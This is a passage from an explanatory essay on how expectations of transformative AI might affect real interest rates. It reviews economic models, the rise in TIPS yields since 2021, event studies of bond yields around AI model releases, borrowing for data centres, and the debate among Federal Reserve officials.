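Many workers might reasonably fear becoming poorer, and even a small chance of it greatly raises the value they place on a safe bond. The thirty-year bond in the earlier example yields 2% when everyone expects growth of 1%. Suppose a worker sees a 20% chance that automation will cut their consumption in year 30 to half of today's level. An extra unit of consumption would then matter twice as much to them as it does now. The bond's payment in that outcome is worth 2 × e^(−0.3), or 1.48 units today, compared with 0.549 in the ordinary case. The yield at which the worker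 is willing to hold the bond falls to about 1.0%.

A 20% chance of a boom raised the yield by only 0.7 points in the same example. The fear of poverty has the larger effect because there is no limit to how much the payment could be worth to someone who has become poor. A worker who gave each outcome a 20% chance would accept a yield of about 1.5%, which is lower than the yield they would accept with no prospect of AI.

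Caleb Maresca of New York University built a full model of this kind, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted its abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Maresca's explanation, quoted in the Blockworks finance newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*, is that workers who live on wages and have no access to risky markets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put these savings into safe assets, which lowers the yield on those assets.

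Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection in their 2023 post and gave two replies. First, they argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who expect to become very rich, and therefore want to spend now, would have the most influence on the rate. Second, they argued that growth above 30% would not be possible without benefits across the whole economy.

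Their later draft contains a model that weakens the point about wealth. When households cannot borrow freely, the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the household that most wants to save, and the income risk this household faces pushes the rate down. The future winners from AI could raise yields by selling their bonds to worried workers. After selling all their bonds, the winners would have to borrow against their expected gains, and lenders might limit how much they could borrow. The effect on yields therefore depends partly on how easily the winners can borrow. Growth still raises the rate in the draft's models, but there the marginal saver's income normally rises with the economy's, whereas in Maresca's 2026 model that saver's income may fall.

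The reply about economy-wide benefits is also incomplete. Explosive growth would make many goods cheap, which would help anyone who has assets or receives transfers, but someone who has only a wage and loses it could still end up poorer.

Inequality can also lower rates without anyone becoming poorer, because rich households save a larger share of their income. *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* uses American household data from 1950 to 2019 and attributes more of the fall in the natural rate to rising income inequality than to the ageing of the baby boomers. If AI profits go mainly to people who are already rich, saving may rise further.

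But firms would also want to borrow for data centres and other equipment, which would push rates up. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an investment boom in which optimism about AI raises the real rate while firms are building. If the boom lasts long enough, the economy ends up with more capital, higher wages and a lower real rate than before the boom. A thirty-year yield would average the higher rates during the boom and the lower rates after it.

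### A race for AI wealth

Interest rates rise sharply in a model Maresca published a year before the one with near-zero rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives and that each household receives a share of the income that used to be wages. In the baseline, the share is proportional to the household's capital on that day. Productivity growth also jumps to 30% a year.

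The model uses two timelines, one from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Without the race for wealth, it is equivalent to the growth half of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument. The first-year interest rates, in percent, are:

| | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra timeline, no race | 3.05 | 7.21 |
| Cotra timeline, race | 9.85 | 12.22 |
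| Metaculus timeline, no race | 3.07 | 5.66 |
| Metaculus timeline, race | 16.34 | 12.47 |

Households in this model initially save about 80% of output. More saving normally lowers interest rates, but rates here are high because households want to own capital, such as machines and buildings, which gives them a claim on the future income from AI. Bonds give no such claim, so borrowers must offer a high rate to compensate lenders for giving up the chance to buy capital. Meanwhile, the ordinary return on capital falls as households accumulate more of it. The Ramsey rule still applies to the bonds, because cutting consumption so sharply today makes its expected growth much steeper.

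All households save equally hard, so each consumes less without increasing its share. Maresca calls the predicted saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less.

The two models predict different interest rates because savers put their money into different assets. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital, so bonds have to compete with it, while many workers in the 2026 model can buy only safe assets. Even the 2025 result depends on bonds not counting towards a household's share of the income from AI. If a government divided this income according to total wealth, including bonds, then bonds would carry the same advantage as capital and would no longer need to pay extra. Their yields would follow the falling return on capital. Maresca describes the two papers as bracketing "the range of theoretical possibilities".

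### Would extra consumption still matter?

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra unit of consumption matters less to richer people. The economist Philip Trammell questions whether this holds when growth brings new products. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society where people can consume only horses. Its economists would find that each extra horse matters less than the one before, but they would be wrong to infer that extra wealth would matter just as little once people could also buy medicine or air travel. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he argues that people may save a lot even if they quickly tire of today's goods, because money will be worth more to them when new ones are available.

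Nicholas Decker argues in a January 2025 post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, that the approach of AGI could lower interest rates by leading people to save more. Economic growth can mean more of the same goods or better ones. If televisions improve while their price stays the same, a dollar buys more enjoyment in the future than it does today.

Whether better quality has this effect depends on σ. Suppose people keep spending the same amount, every good becomes twice as good, and official statistics miss the improvement. If σ = 1, the interest rate does not move, because a dollar buys twice as much quality but each unit of quality matters half as much to people who are already better off. Decker's result requires σ above 1, which may hold, since the survey regressions imply a value of about 1.9. But statistical agencies try to count better quality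 as a fall in price. To the extent that they succeed, inflation-linked bonds pay out a fixed amount of quality, and the ordinary Ramsey rule applies.

*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, raises the new-goods objection. A commenter replied that new products have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption but have not stopped it. Most investors who expected AI to make them rich would probably expect an extra dollar to matter less to them, so low rates would still be some evidence that investors do not expect AI to make them rich. The regressions fit this view, since β was positive even though the growth they cover included many new products. The commenter accepted that AI could change the pattern if it let people buy much longer lives.

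Relative consumption raises a similar problem. If people cared only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, they would not feel richer in a boom that enriched everyone equally, and interest rates would not respond. Chow and colleagues concede this extreme case, but faster growth still raises the rate as long as people also care about their own consumption. If the boom were unequal, people who cared about their relative position might save more because they expected to fall behind, even if their own incomes were rising.

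### Extinction and saving

These objections don't affect the claim that extinction risk raises interest rates, which rests on people saving less when they expect to die sooner. There is good evidence that individuals do this. Chow and colleagues review two studies from Malawi. In one, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives there. In the other, an experiment, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

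The evidence from Huntington's disease is less relevant than it seems. Someone who expects to die early may skip college but still save for their family, because children can inherit savings but not a degree. Extinction would leave no heirs, so expecting it could reduce saving more than expecting only one's own death.

The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war. The 2023 draft reports that greater fear went with higher saving in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and in American data over the Cold War, but with lower saving across 19 rich countries in the 1980s. The draft probably misstates the survey's result, because the article by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod that reported it is titled *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The title suggests that greater fear went with lower saving, as the theory predicts. All of this evidence is correlational,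 and many people expected to survive a nuclear war.

Another objection is that people plan for the worlds in which they survive. Savings make no difference if the world ends, so a sensible person might prepare only for the case in which it does not. This reasoning is flawed because money spent today brings enjoyment in both cases. Still, the benefit from spending it sooner is surprisingly small. Suppose a household has enough money for fifty years of steady spending, the interest rate is zero, and it learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five years. With σ = 1, its best plan is to spend 82% more in each of the first five years and 9% less in each year after that. The household gains only as much from this plan as it would from a 3% increase in its steady spending.

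For the same risk, the Ramsey rule implies that the yield on a bond that matures just after the five years should rise by about 14 percentage points. This large rise depends on households acting on a fairly small incentive. Many might not act, out of habit or because they do not like to think about the risk, and rates would then rise by less than the rule implies.

Catastrophes that leave survivors are a more serious problem because expecting one could lower interest rates instead of raising them. If AI destroyed much of the economy but not humanity, a safe bond would pay out when people were poorest. Investors who feared this would want more bonds, which would push yields down. Chow and colleagues' definition of unaligned AI excludes this case, but someone who fears AI may consider a partial disaster more likely than a total one.

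| Objection | Case it affects | Effect on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty that includes becoming poorer | Growth | Lowers it and could reverse the sign |
| Gains that go to a few | Growth | Lowers it and could reverse the sign |
| New or better goods | Growth | Weakens the rise and could reverse the sign |
| Relative consumption | Growth | Weakens the rise, or cancels it in the extreme case |
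| Planning for survival | Extinction | Weakens the rise |
| Disasters with survivors | Extinction, if investors expect a partial disaster instead | Lowers it and could reverse the sign |

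## What bond yields have done since 2020

Real yields are no longer low by the standards of the past two decades. The 30-year TIPS yield fell to a low of −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). It was 1.6% at the end of 2022, just before Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument. In March 2026 Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, and on 20 August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%. No such sale had reached 3% since October 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). By early December the ten-year real yield was 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). The 30-year yield is usually higher, so it was probably above 3%.

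In the earlier worked example, where the yield would be 2% without AI, a 30-year yield of 3% implies about a 27% chance of explosive growth from year 20, provided that nothing else has raised yields. That is a lot to assume. The 30-year TIPS yield peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026), and the same calculation would turn that into a 54% chance. (Few of these bonds existed then, which made their prices erratic.)

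Many estimates of r* have risen too, by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021, including those from surveys of forecasters, the Fed's projections and the term-structure models. The Laubach–Williams models show a smaller rise.

The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the increase. About 60% of the rise in the 30-year real yield between November 2021 and August 2026 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before that release, few investors were thinking about AI.

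The increase in 2026 is harder to rule out. The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February to 5.66% on 5 October, then fell to 5.30% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September came from real rates rather than expected inflation. TipsWatch attributes most of the rise to an inflation shock. The two accounts are compatible, because investors who expect the Fed to fight inflation with higher rates will demand higher real yields.

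### News and the rise in r*

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested the two most popular explanations, AI and government debt, with an event study, which measures how prices move in a short window around a piece of news.

They used four market-based estimates of r*, each from a different term-structure model and looking five to ten years ahead. Only two of the models remove the liquidity premium as well as the term premium. The estimates change daily, so they can show a reaction to a single announcement.

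Christensen and Rudebusch then listed 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They also listed 52 dates of news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates, surprise deals and election results. They added up the changes in r* within a three-day window around each date. If AI news drove the rise in r*, much of that rise should fall inside the windows around AI releases.

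The table gives the changes from each estimate's low point to September 2025, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

| Term-structure model | All days | AI releases | Fiscal news | Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR | 96 | −27 | 17 | −31 |
| DKW | 147 | −35 | 34 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | −26 | 18 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for liquidity | 100 | −23 | 21 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | −28 | 23 | −23 |

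On average, r* rose by 116 basis points overall but fell by 28 around AI releases. The fall was statistically significant for three of the four estimates, though for two of those only at the 10% level. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, but that effect was too small to distinguish from chance. That share is probably an upper estimate, because the list of fiscal events was deliberately broad.

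Looking only at releases could miss an effect of AI on r*, so the analysis also covers Fed meetings. Sebastian Hillenbrand had found that nearly all the decline in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in three-day windows around these meetings. Investors may therefore wait for the Fed's interpretation before they act on other news, which means AI could have raised r* around the meetings instead of around releases. But r* fell around the meetings too. Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise in r* a puzzle.

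They warn that the sample is short, they may have chosen the wrong dates, and the estimates of r* are imprecise. News about AI may also reach investors gradually, through earnings calls, rumours and everyday use. r* seems to have risen in many countries, so the cause may be global. They suggest that foreign governments may be buying fewer Western bonds, investors may want more compensation for inflation risk since the pandemic, or the move to low-carbon energy may be absorbing savings.

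An event study also detects only the effects of surprises. If investors had expected rapid progress for months, a new model that confirmed their expectation would leave yields unchanged, even if the expectation had already raised them. The results are therefore good evidence that model releases did not raise r*, but weaker evidence that beliefs about AI did not raise it.

### Yields around AI releases

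Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields themselves, using longer windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each model release. They chose long windows because outside experts often see a model before its release and investors may need weeks to work out what it means. Christensen and Rudebusch object that long windows also pick up more unrelated news.

The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points around the average release at some maturities, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. TIPS yields also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

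Bond prices rise when yields fall, but some summaries reverse this. For example, MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* refers to "falling bond prices".

To check whether the falls were a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with the changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. With the shorter windows, after a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With the longer windows, it would arise about 13% of the time, which is not significant by the usual standards.

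They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the median Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. The forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only when the date moved earlier. In the shorter windows, the more a release brought the date forward, the more the ten-year TIPS yield tended to fall (a rank correlation of 0.61). In the longer windows, this relationship was much weaker and not significant.

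If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17.

The results are also fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could easily have moved yields by itself. The results remain statistically significant if any one date is removed, but not if certain pairs or trios are.

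The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese company DeepSeek, and did not separate good news from bad. It concluded that the releases had made investors expect slower growth, think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. The 2026 version drops DeepSeek, adds ChatGPT and the 2025 releases, and treats that conclusion as one possibility among several.

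One reason for the change is that the implied shifts in belief are implausibly large. In the paper's simple model, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the growth Americans can normally expect.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, raises a different doubt. Nearly all the models in the 2025 version were closed, meaning that their developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, secret. Björkegren added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Over windows of 15 trading days on either side, the changes in 30-year yields were, in basis points:

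| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 |
| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 |

When all the releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero. The rise around open models is the less certain part of this result, since in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with the main finding of the 2026 version. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good news, but the fall was less statistically significant.

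Open and closed models use similar technology, so a general belief about AI and growth cannot easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest. With so few releases, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

### What the falls could mean

If the falls are real, the Ramsey rule suggests that investors came to expect slower growth. Since yields fell most around good news for AI, these investors would have to believe that better AI makes people, or at least bond buyers, poorer. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that forecasts of long-run consumption growth drop after a major release, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

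A second possibility is that the releases made investors less afraid of extinction. Money is worthless after extinction, so a lower risk of extinction should raise the price of every asset that pays out on a given date by the same proportion. The price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to a TIPS of the same maturity should therefore not change. Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds became relatively more expensive at maturities of nine years and above, so less fear of extinction cannot be the only cause. The same test applies to unlimited abundance, which would also make money useless.

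If precautionary saving against uncertain growth explained the falls, distant forward rates should have fallen more than near ones, because uncertainty about the growth rate accumulates over time. Real forward rates for periods beyond ten years instead fell by about 0.1 percentage points at every horizon. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that growth uncertainty played little role. But their test assumes that AI changes growth to a new constant rate, so it does not cover workers' fear of losing their jobs. If that fear had caused the falls, investors should also have demanded a higher return on shares relative to bonds. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases.

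The most optimistic explanation, which Kung, Lustig and Paron argue for in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that yields fell because investors expect AI to raise growth and so improve the government's finances. Tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending does not. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, productivity growth 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If investors priced this in fully, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points (the post also gives a figure of 101). Congress would undo the gain if it gave the extra revenue back in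 tax cuts, as it did in the early 2000s.

If this account is right, government debt should look safer after a release, so the price of insurance against a US default should fall and corporate bonds should look riskier by comparison. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of default insurance, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields did not widen around good news.

Better public finances could still explain part of the fall in yields, because safer government debt should lower premiums. The daily averages in Christensen and Rudebusch's paper imply that the TIPS forward rate for years five to ten fell by about 63 basis points in total during the AI windows, while r* fell by 28. The remaining 35 points would be a fall in premiums. But the fall in the forward rate is not statistically significant, and the models do not separate r* from premiums precisely.

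### Borrowing for data centres

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. A company only needs to expect a profit to build a data centre. If it borrows to build one, it competes for savings with governments, homebuyers and other companies, and yields must rise to attract enough lenders.

The five biggest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and their annual spending is forecast to be close to $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). US private investment totals about $5.5 trillion a year, but it has stayed roughly constant as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has weakened. High interest rates have discouraged homebuilding, and data centres have made construction more expensive. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, concludes that the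 AI boom has not yet raised total investment. If housing recovered while AI spending kept growing, the upward pressure on interest rates would be much stronger.

The borrowing may affect long-term yields more than it affects r*. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, point out that much of the finance comes from long-term bonds. Investors then have to hold more long-term debt and may demand a higher term premium. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (June 2026) reported that the wave of bond sales was one reason Treasury yields had risen since the start of the year.

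But AI companies' bonds raise Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that many of these companies have had to pay a larger premium over Treasury yields since late 2025. Their bonds have therefore become less like government debt.

Borrowing by AI companies cannot explain the jump in yields in 2021 and 2022, which came before the AI boom. It may have helped raise yields in 2026, but the event studies would have missed this effect. Christensen and Rudebusch's data stop in September 2025, about when AI companies began to issue bonds faster, and companies announce spending plans and bond sales on different days from model releases.

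### The disagreement at the Federal Reserve

Fed officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower r*. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued in February 2026 that AI would raise it because companies would want more capital to take advantage of AI and households would save less in expectation of higher wages. Barr had already raised his estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity.

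Fed chair Kevin Warsh and Stephen Miran, who was a Fed governor when he made the argument in late 2025, expect AI to allow lower rates. In their view, AI reduces production costs and lets the economy produce more, so the Fed could keep rates low without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower r*.

Both sides expect faster productivity growth and disagree largely about timing. If companies and households spend the gains before they arrive, demand will exceed what the economy can produce, and interest rates will have to rise. If production expands first, inflation will fall and the Fed can cut rates. But people would eventually spend their higher incomes, and the Ramsey rule links faster consumption growth to a higher real rate. The case for lower rates over the next few years is therefore stronger than the case for a lower long-run r*.

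So far the evidence is mixed. The Minneapolis Fed article finds that AI is adding to demand and to some prices, with no visible disinflation yet, which favours Barr's view. The falls in yields around AI releases fit the view of Warsh and Miran better. In Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around good news, as they would if investors expected the Fed to cut rates soon. A change in beliefs about growth in the 2040s should mainly affect long maturities. However, Warsh's argument depends on lower inflation, and the inflation rates implied by short-term bonds did not fall around the same releases.

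Yields kept rising. On 29 July 2026, Warsh said that nominal and real yields had become "materially higher" in the 42 days since the Fed's previous meeting (DoubleLine, *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields*, 2026).
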